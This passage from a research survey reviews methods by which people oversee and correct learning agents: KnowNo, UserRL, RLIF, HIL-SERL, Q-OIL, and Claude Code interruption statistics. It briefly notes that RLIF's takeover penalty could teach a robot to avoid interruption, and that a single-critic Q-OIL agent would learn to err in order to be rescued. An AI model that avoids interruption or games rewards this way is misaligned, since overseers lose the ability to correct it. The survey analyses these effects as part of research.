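In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In KnowNo, their system, a language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. To find out how far to trust these probabilities, they collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each, which took 1.5 to 4 hours.

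Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time. The program ranks the 400 examples by the probability that the model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest, and takes the 341st value as its threshold. If this value is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 in a new situation. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. If the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one, both remain, and the robot asks the person to choose.

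If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the right option stays on the list with a probability of at least $341/401$, just over 85%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but with a worse model the threshold falls, more options stay on the list and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter so that they could use the same 400 examples for many new situations. For tasks with several steps, they ranked each example by the correct step to which the model gave the lowest probability.

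"Robots That Ask For Help: Uncertainty Alignment for Large Language Model Planners" compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that lists options from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. The paper set this total so that both methods produced equally good plans.

| Task on a real robot | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
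| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen requests | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen requests | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen requests | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking questions nearly doubled the robot's success at sorting food, but the robot interrupted its user at least once in 92% of those trials. The requests were ambiguous by design, so the robot might ask fewer questions in ordinary use. With GPT-3.5 as its language model instead, the robot reached the same target for kitchen plans by asking 86% of the time.

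The guarantee covers the robot's plan but not how its arm carries out the plan, which is why the kitchen tasks succeeded less often than the plans did. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which was a weakness of the off-switch game too. But unlike HG-DAgger's drivers, the person doesn't have to watch for trouble, because the robot stops and asks by itself.

### Training on whole conversations

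KnowNo's robot asks for help only when its threshold is met, and it always asks which option the person wants. An agent could also learn what to ask. InstructGPT's training does little to encourage clarifying questions, because each episode ends after one response, before the person's reply could lead to a better answer.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on conversations of up to 16 turns. They built eight environments in which the agent has to get information from a user, persuade the user or complete a task for them. In one, it books travel for someone who reveals preferences only when asked. In another, it guesses what the user is thinking of. At each turn the agent can speak to the user, search for information or submit an answer. A language model plays the user, and in most environments fixed rules score the progress made in each turn.

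The agent's message is an action, and the user's reply is part of the next state. This makes the user part of the environment, like the office workers in Sutton and Barto's example, except that these users exchange messages with the agent.

The main difficulty was how to reward a good question. Training collapsed when each turn was rewarded only for its own progress, because a question that rules out half the possibilities receives no reward by itself. Scoring the whole conversation and giving every turn equal credit worked better. The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The scoring method that worked best discounted later progress. With a discount factor of 0.9, a correct guess on the third turn counts 0.81 and one on the sixth counts 0.59, so the agent learns not to prolong the conversation.

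Alibaba's Qwen3 models first imitated conversations by GPT-4o. They then trained in five of the eight environments and were tested in all eight. Without the imitation step, they stopped improving early in training.

| Model | Average score | Travel booking | Guessing the user's thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, trained with discounted scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| The same, trained with undiscounted scores | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
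| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, no such training | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The small trained model beat two leading models of the time on average, but that average depends heavily on travel booking, which supplied 471 of the 1,010 test cases. If all eight environments counted equally, the scores would be 0.65 for the trained model, 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.62 for GPT-4o. The training clearly helped Qwen3, but it did not make the model better at conversation in general than the larger models, which did much better at guessing games.

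Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with real people in two of the environments, and the agents did better. In the guessing game, the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 56% to 78%. The simulated user tended to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, by contrast, the advantage of training with a human model shrank when the agents worked with real people. Together, the results suggest that simulated users can be less helpful than real people as well as more predictable.

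### Choosing what help to offer

Sometimes the person has to make the decision and the agent can only advise. Advice can do harm, because people often accept a wrong recommendation even when they would have decided correctly alone. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose what help to show people. The study appeared in a computing journal in 2026, according to an announcement by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS).

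Participants read about a fictional person and chose the more suitable of two sets of exercises. For each question, the agent could do one of four things:

- show nothing
- show an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", without a recommendation
- show a recommendation with an explanation
- offer a recommendation that the participant had to click to see

The state recorded the kind of question, the participant's earlier results, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the participant's need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. The reward combined two aims:

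$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and $d$ is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 trains for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains for learning.

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help on 24 questions each, then trained the agent on the records using Q-learning. The records contained 3,408 decisions, or about 13 on average for each pairing of the 64 states and four actions. The policy trained for accuracy mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong.

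Two experiments tested the policies on new participants, with an AI that was right 71% of the time in one and 73% in the other. The first had 316 participants and compared the accuracy and learning policies with the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation. The second had 964 participants and added a policy trained for both aims, a random policy, and a policy that always showed an explanation without a recommendation.

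The accuracy policy beat the usual design in both experiments, for people with low and with high need for cognition. In the first experiment, the evidence was stronger for the high group ($p = 0.0003$) than for the low group ($p = 0.01$). In the second, the policy also beat the other two fixed or random designs. A different group modestly outperformed the AI in each experiment. In the first, the high group answered 75% of questions correctly with the policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, the low group answered 77% correctly, compared with 73% for the AI.

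The experiments also depended on information that a real system would not have. The agent's input included whether the AI's recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Because there were only two options, a program with this information could always give the right answer by switching whenever its recommendation was wrong. A real system would have to estimate its own reliability, and the experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain if it did.

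Training policies to improve people's learning mostly failed. In the first experiment, the learning policy and the usual design produced almost the same results on the later test, with a difference of 0.06 standard deviations for the low group and -0.07 for the high group. The margins of error were wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. The low group did learn more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy ($p = 0.02$), but this result did not recur in the larger experiment, where no policy had a significant overall effect on learning. The reward for learning came late and was hard to trace to any one piece of help, and few of the available kinds of help taught people much.

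When people had to click to see a recommendation, those with a high need for cognition did so 52% of the time and the others only 21%, so the second group often went without the help offered. In the second experiment, people in that group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations ($p = 0.04$). They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

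## 2017 to 2026: several channels at once, on robots and in software agents

A person with an artificial arm has to control it and is also the best judge of how well it moves. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) tested whether one person can do both at once. Thirteen participants trained a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. A program bent and straightened the robot's right elbow, and a learning agent had to make the left elbow match. The participants flexed one wrist when the right elbow bent and relaxed it when the elbow straightened, while an armband sent their forearm muscle activity to the agent. With the other hand, they pressed keys to give a reward of 1 or a punishment of -0.5, which the program added to the task's own reward.

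The participants also did each job alone. Doing both at once made no significant difference to the agent's final accuracy, the quality of the muscle signals or the amount of feedback. People tended to give less feedback when they also had to steer, especially while the elbow was moving, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both. With 13 people and an easy task, the study could have missed a real drawback to doing both. The agent also did about as well without human rewards, so the experiment could not show whether steering made the rewards less useful.

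Under the four paradigms, the muscle signal was a message rather than an override. It was part of the agent's state, along with the angle of the left elbow, and the agent still chose every movement.

### What a robot can learn from a takeover

A person who takes the controls away from a robot gives it information without pressing a reward button. HG-DAgger treats the person's actions as examples, and trains the policy to make them as probable as possible:

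$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_H \mid s)$$

A robot that only copies can hardly become better than the person it copies. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, relied instead on the moment at which the person steps in. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has not shown the car how to drive, but the car must have done something wrong earlier. RLIF has no task reward. The only signal is

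$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps. The data also includes the person's own actions, but they don't have to be good.

On a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

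In simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the person with a program whose skill they could vary. The table gives scores for turning a pen with a robot hand, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Score of the simulated person | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

RLIF far outperformed its weakest teacher because the simulated person could be much better at judging when to step in than at choosing actions. A policy, which could be very poor, chose the person's actions, and a separate set of value estimates determined when to step in. When takeovers came at random, RLIF lost its advantage over HG-DAgger.

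The theoretical guarantee reflects this split. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy, $V_{\text{act}}$ the value of the person's own policy, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ the value of a policy that acted on the person's judgement. RLIF falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\min\{V^* - V_{\text{judge}},\; V^* - V_{\text{act}}\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much worse than the person's choice an action must be before the person steps in, and $\varepsilon$ is how often the learned policy departs from the person's choices. The corresponding limit for DAgger replaces the minimum with $V^* - V_{\text{act}}$. If the best policy earns 10, the person earns 6, and their judgement is good enough to earn 9, the first part of the limit is 1 for RLIF and 4 for DAgger.

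RLIF deliberately penalizes the agent for takeovers, the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong wanted for a safely interruptible agent. Under RLIF, their warehouse robot would learn to stay inside. The method therefore suits training sessions in which people step in only because the robot has made a mistake.

### Letting the task decide

Jianlan Luo also led work on HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The robot received a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. It was not trained to copy the person, and it received no penalty for a takeover. A classifier, which needed about five minutes of example data, used camera images to decide whether the task was finished.

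The program keeps two stores of data. One begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and the other collects what happens during training. Steps from a takeover go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from the two stores, so the program uses human data more often than its share of the total. All the data go through the same update, which moves the value of each action towards

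$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The policy shifts towards actions with high values but keeps some randomness to continue exploring. A correction that leads to success gains value, and the robot tends to repeat it until it finds something better. Discounting gives quicker successes a higher value, so the robot can become faster than its teacher.

HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task in the study, including assembling an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate, and its successful attempts took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. For the three tasks in the table, Luo and colleagues also trained a version without takeovers, which had 200 demonstrations to make up for their absence.

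| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL without takeovers | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The imitation results for the first two tasks come from HG-DAgger, which received as many corrections as HIL-SERL. For the pan, where a person can hardly step in during a flip, imitation used only demonstrations. Takeovers helped most with tasks where the robot has to keep adjusting its movement.

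Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, and found that short, specific corrections worked better. The repeated takeovers make the value estimates too high, especially early in training, so a position from which only the person can finish the task is rated as highly as one from which the robot can.

### Penalising the last half-second

RLIF puts its penalty on a single action, though a person usually needs a moment to notice a problem and react. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty over several recent steps, much as TAMER did with button presses. If $t$ is the robot's last step before the person takes over, the reward for each of the last few steps becomes

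$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda \rho^i, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

With the paper's settings, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, counting back from the takeover. The robot makes seven decisions a second, so the three penalties cover a little under half a second. Only the first two takeovers in each attempt count, which keeps the total penalty below 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

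Res-HIL also imitates the corrections. It starts with a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and learns an adjustment to add to each action. If the frozen policy would move the arm 3 millimetres to the left and the person moves it 1 millimetre to the right, the adjustment to imitate is 4 millimetres to the right. At the same time, Res-HIL uses reinforcement learning to search for adjustments that increase the reward.

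The table compares success rates with those of HIL-SERL, which started from the same demonstrations but had to learn the whole task. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others.

| Task | Frozen policy alone | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
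| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 44% | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Much of the advantage on the cable tasks probably comes from the frozen policy, which already succeeded at them about half the time or more. To separate the effects, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on the peg task, the easiest one. Without the penalties, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without imitating the corrections, it reached only 20%. Imitation mattered more than the penalties, at least on this task and with operators who followed a consistent rule for stepping in.

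HIL-SERL's result for the vent lid shows a risk of relying on the task reward. The robot was supposed to insert one edge first, but in the attempts counted as failures it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. *ReF-HIL* (2026), from the same month as Res-HIL, accounts for human choices in another way, by shaping the value estimates around the actions people take when they correct the robot.

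### When people step in, and how well they correct

All these methods make assumptions about people that few researchers had checked. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots, while they supervised a simulated arm that was learning three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task until it performed well, and used its value estimates to judge everyone's actions.

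People tended to take over after a period in which the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen. They were not responding to a single bad action, since the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The simulated people in RLIF had instead reacted to the quality of the current action.

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by taking the number of steps needed to reach the goal after it and dividing by the number needed after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. If the best action would leave the robot ten steps from the goal, an average correction would leave it more than 30 steps away. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70%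 of corrections, depending on the participant. Corrections may have scored worse than demonstrations partly because takeovers begin in awkward positions.

People also sometimes solved the task differently from the robot, for example by grasping an object from the other side. A robot that copies such corrections has to combine two incompatible plans.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of a human who takes over when the value of the robot's situation has risen by less than a set threshold over the last nine steps. The threshold that best fitted the data was negative, so the modelled human mostly takes over when the value has fallen rather than when it has merely stopped rising. On new data, only 17.5% of the takeovers the model predicted happened, compared with 11.4% for a model based on the current action and 8.4% for random guesses.

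The model did better at predicting which learning methods would work. Four people trained robots with six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the model ranked the algorithms in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.0. But the test covered only six algorithms, two of them versions of Q-OIL, and a ranking does not show whether the model correctly predicts the size of the differences. The choice of model can change a comparison considerably. HG-DAgger looked better with simulated people who reacted to single actions, while HIL-SERL looked better with simulated people who stepped in at random.

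### A bonus and two critics

Q-OIL uses corrections as suggestions about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus $b$, so the robot is more likely to try similar actions. It keeps two sets of value estimates, or critics, and moves them towards these targets:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \\ Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \end{aligned}$$

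The bonus $b$ is 0 when the robot is in control. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q_{\text{opt}}$ and weakly imitates the corrections. Both critics take the value of the next state from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus.

Suppose a robot makes two poor moves, a person takes over for steps 3 and 4, and the robot finishes the task at step 5. HG-DAgger learns to copy the person's actions in steps 3 and 4. HIL-SERL learns from all five steps, with a reward of 1 at the end. The other methods add the following signals or use them instead, with a bonus of 0.1 for Q-OIL.

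| Step | In control | RLIF | Res-HIL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | 0 | -0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot | -1 | -0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Person | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 4 | Person | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 5 | Robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the policy now repeats these five actions. The next table works backwards from the reward of 1 at step 5 to show why Q-OIL needs two critics.

| Step | Task critic | Optimistic critic | A single critic with the bonus |
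|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

With two critics, the bonus raises only the values of the person's actions. A single critic also passes the value of step 3, including the bonuses, back to step 2, where the robot made the mistake that led to the takeover. Suppose the robot had a better move at step 2 that would have finished the task at step 4 without help. That move is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which is more than the mistake's true value of 0.73 but less than the 0.90 that a single critic gives it. With a single critic, the robot would therefore learn to make the mistake and be rescued, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle learned to ride in circles to collect its bonuses.

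Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this effect on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, but with two critics the agent reached the goal. On simulated robots, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

Knox and Stone used a similar safeguard in 2010. They let a trainer's predicted approval affect an agent's choices but not its learning. Q-OIL's bonus can still influence the final choice. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, but old takeovers stay in the data, so an action that only the person has taken keeps its full bonus until the robot tries it too. With their usual bonus of 0.025 and a reward of 1 for success, the bonus can only reverse a choice between actions of nearly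 equal value.

In the trials with four people and simulated robots, Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On a real arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of these real-arm tests. The training budgets were also small, so the results show that Q-OIL learns faster, but they do not contradict HIL-SERL's perfect scores after longer training.

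For two harder tasks, the researchers used a two-armed robot and a pretrained policy of the same kind as RT-2. They compared Q-OIL with the strongest alternative, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections.

| Task | Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Alternative | 0% | 25.2% |
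| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Alternative | 30% | 23.8% |

The bottle result comes from 30 attempts, but the coffee bean result comes from only ten per method, so the difference of seven successes to three could be chance. Q-OIL's advantage also depends on people making mistakes. In simulations with perfect corrections, HG-DAgger and similar methods were competitive.

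### A second agent at the controls

Even efficient methods keep a person busy. In tests by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, a person controlled the robot for 54% of HIL-SERL's training steps. UniIntervene++ hands most of this work to a second agent, which decides who controls the robot for the next stretch of time. It can choose one of three programs:

- the policy that is learning the task
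- a correction program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which estimates where the objects are and carries out a planned sequence of movements and grasps

The second agent uses a form of Q-learning, and its reward is the task's reward minus small penalties for using either helper and for long stretches of control. It could still come to rely on a good helper and never detect that the learning policy had improved. The program therefore schedules regular periods in which the policy must act alone, and lengthens them when the policy keeps up with the demonstration. The person can still take over at any time for safety.

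Across five tasks on a real robot, the trained policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. Helpers and people together controlled 56% of the steps, about the same share as people alone controlled under HIL-SERL, so the robot did not need less help. As the policy for one task improved from 0% to 88% success, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

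Unlike the Blocker in Saunders and colleagues' Atari study, the second agent keeps learning as the policy improves. But UniIntervene++ moves some human effort to an earlier stage, because CodePolicy relies on knowledge of how to do each task. Without it, the robot failed completely on both tasks that Lin and colleagues tested. The 0.77% figure also excludes the time a person spends watching in case the robot does something dangerous.

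### Six kinds of feedback

Takeovers, demonstrations and ratings can also all serve as evidence about what a person wants. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the reward model learns from |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
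| Demonstration | An expert's clip, which should beat random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a clip, which should beat the original |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups |

Ratings and descriptions are numbers, so the models learn to predict them directly. The other four kinds are choices between two options, and the models learn from them using the Bradley-Terry formula. A demonstration starts as an override, with the person in full control, and here becomes part of the reward.

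Metz and colleagues tested the reward models in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptions generally did well and were less affected by errors, while demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Comparisons, the standard choice for training language models, were not clearly the best. A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it would perform. For a simulated humanoid, models that agreed poorly with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour.

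Combining the six kinds of feedback was less successful. Averaging the models' predictions, with or without extra weight for the more confident ones, did as well as the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker.

All the feedback came from programs that had access to the true reward or to expert policies. Errors were random and of similar size for every kind of feedback, but real people may find some kinds much harder to give, such as a single number that describes a group of similar situations. Q-OIL's participants were also worse at correcting than at demonstrating, and the simulation did not include this difference.

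### One session with a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands. Someone who asks one to add a date filter to a shop's sales report can use all four channels during the session.

| Event | Channel | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The person gives the task, and later answers a question about which date to use | Message | The text the model reads before its next action |
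| The person refuses a command that would delete the test database | Override | The action that the computer carries out |
| The person corrects a heading in the file the agent is editing | Human agent | The file the agent finds at its next step |
| The person rates the result | Human reward | Nothing in this session, but perhaps the training of a later model |

The model's weights don't change during the session, so it adapts only because each new message becomes part of its input. A refusal usually becomes part of the input too, so the model can look for another way to do the job. This makes the refusal both an override and a message, unlike the unexplained blocks in Abel and colleagues' experiments.

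Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, on complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The table lists the most common reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

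| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
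| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

Many interruptions are therefore messages that the person has to stop the agent to send. Claude itself sorted the reasons for interrupting into categories, and the researchers could not check the underlying conversations because of privacy rules. Anthropic also points out that people who often stop the agent may not stop it at the right moments.

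By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. The prompts can add up quickly, since Anthropic reports in a separate study of about 400,000 sessions that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

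Experienced users rely less on these prompts. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to move from checking every action to watching and stepping in, as HG-DAgger's drivers did. Some of the change may reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who dislike it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

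Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. For other agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

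The person's correction to the heading, like the worker who walked into the warehouse aisle, can make the agent's plan out of date. If the agent writes its next edit from its old copy of the file, it erases the correction, so it has to read the file again first.

A rating at the end of the session helps only if the developer trains on it, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the GPT-4o update. Interruptions are more plentiful than ratings and could in principle serve as a reward. But if a developer followed RLIF's rule of penalising the last action before each interruption, many of the penalties would be undeserved, because in at least 19% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

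## How researchers have classified human involvement, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2024, five groups of researchers classified the ways people take part in reinforcement learning, each by a different principle. None of them arrived at the four paradigms in the 2026 SHARPIE manuscript. The same act can be classified differently under different principles. Stopping a coding agent to add a missing fact is a message if classified by its purpose, and an override if classified by its effect on the agent's next command. Which classification is more useful depends on what one wants to know.

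### By the signal that changes

Abel and colleagues looked at what passes between the agent and its environment: the state the agent observes, the reward it receives and the action it sends. A person can alter one, two or all three of these, which gives $2^3 - 1 = 7$ combinations. Abel and colleagues called the three simplest combinations state manipulation, reward shaping and action pruning, and left the rest for later research.

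This scheme suits an engineer who wants to control an agent without knowing how it learns. For example, a program can train an agent in simulation by sending it simulated states and rewards, and keep its actions from reaching the real environment until a person decides that the agent is ready. The same program works with any agent. However, the agent cannot ask the person anything, and the person cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows. The scheme also has no place for a human teammate. Abel and colleagues named extending it to several agents as a further challenge.

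### By content and timing

A common older division was into advice, evaluative feedback and demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani point out that these overlap, because some papers count feedback as advice and a few even count demonstrations. They define advice as anything a teacher communicates without doing the task, and divide it by what it says and when it comes:

- **General advice** makes sense at any time, so the teacher can give it before training starts. It includes constraints, such as a speed limit, and rules about what to do in which situation.
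- **Guidance** concerns the agent's next action, as when a dispatcher tells the warehouse cart to turn left.
- **Feedback** concerns an action the agent has already taken. It is evaluative if it only judges the action, and corrective if it also names a better one.

Timing matters because the agent must apply guidance to its current state and a correction to an earlier state. If someone calls "left" just after the cart has passed the junction, an agent that treats the word as guidance will look for a left turn in the middle of the aisle.

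Najar and Chetouani consider separately where advice enters the learning program. The instruction "turn left" can add a reward for left turns, raise the agent's estimate of their value, make them more probable in its policy, or determine only the current action. In the last case, if the agent must obey, the same instruction would count as an override in the SHARPIE division.

The survey leaves out demonstrations, which other surveys had already covered, so it is not a guide to the whole field. It is most useful for deciding how a program should interpret a stream of human remarks.

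### By the demands on the person

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, modeled the person as the decision-maker, a role usually given to the learner. The person's actions are their answers, and their state is whatever the learner shows them of its progress. The researchers compared interactions by how much the person has to look at, how much they have to supply, whether they can single out parts of what they see, and how many different answers they could give. They named the four resulting groups Showing, Categorizing, Sorting and Evaluating.

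The table shows the results of their formulas for a ten-step attempt with four possible actions at each step. The last two columns give their study participants' order of preference for the four groups.

| Group | Example | Possible answers | Preference, landing task | Preference, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrate the task | $4^{10}$, about a million | 1st | 3rd |
| Categorizing | Reward or punish one attempt | 2 | 3rd | 1st |
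| Sorting | Pick the better of two attempts | 2 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Evaluating | Mark the good parts of an attempt | $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ | 4th | 4th |

The names can mislead. A press of TAMER's reward button, which most authors call evaluative feedback, belongs to Categorizing.

The study had 144 participants. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captions for photographs, and everyone tried all four kinds of interaction. For Evaluating, they marked the best stretch of a flight with a slider or selected the part of a photograph that best justified its caption. In both tasks, people rated Evaluating the hardest, most frustrating and most needlessly complex of the four.

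Koppol and colleagues had expected the burden to grow with the number of possible answers, but Showing had by far the most and was among the easiest. With the slider, people could select only one continuous stretch of a flight, and a ten-step flight contains just 55. They still found choosing a stretch harder than flying the craft, probably because a pilot doesn't consider every possible flight.

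As a second measure of mental load, participants had to press a key while they worked whenever a circle turned pink. Slow reactions suggested a heavy load. In the caption task, reactions were fastest during Evaluating, even though people had rated it the most demanding interaction. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people took longer over those answers and so had more time to watch the circle. The study trained no agents, so it did not measure which answers teach best.

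Still, Koppol and colleagues put demonstrations under Showing and corrections under Evaluating, whereas the SHARPIE manuscript puts both under overrides. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants were much better at demonstrating than at correcting, so choosing overrides does not by itself determine how hard participants will have to work.

### By phase of development

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all reinforcement learning involves people, even if the finished agent works alone. They adapted the stages of ordinary software development into four phases:

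1. In development, specialists define the problem, including the states, the actions and the reward function.
2. During learning, experts in the task give feedback, advice and demonstrations.
3. In evaluation, experts inspect and test the policy. They decide whether it is ready, needs more training or solves the wrong problem.
4. After deployment, customers and users decide where and how to use the agent, and work with it.

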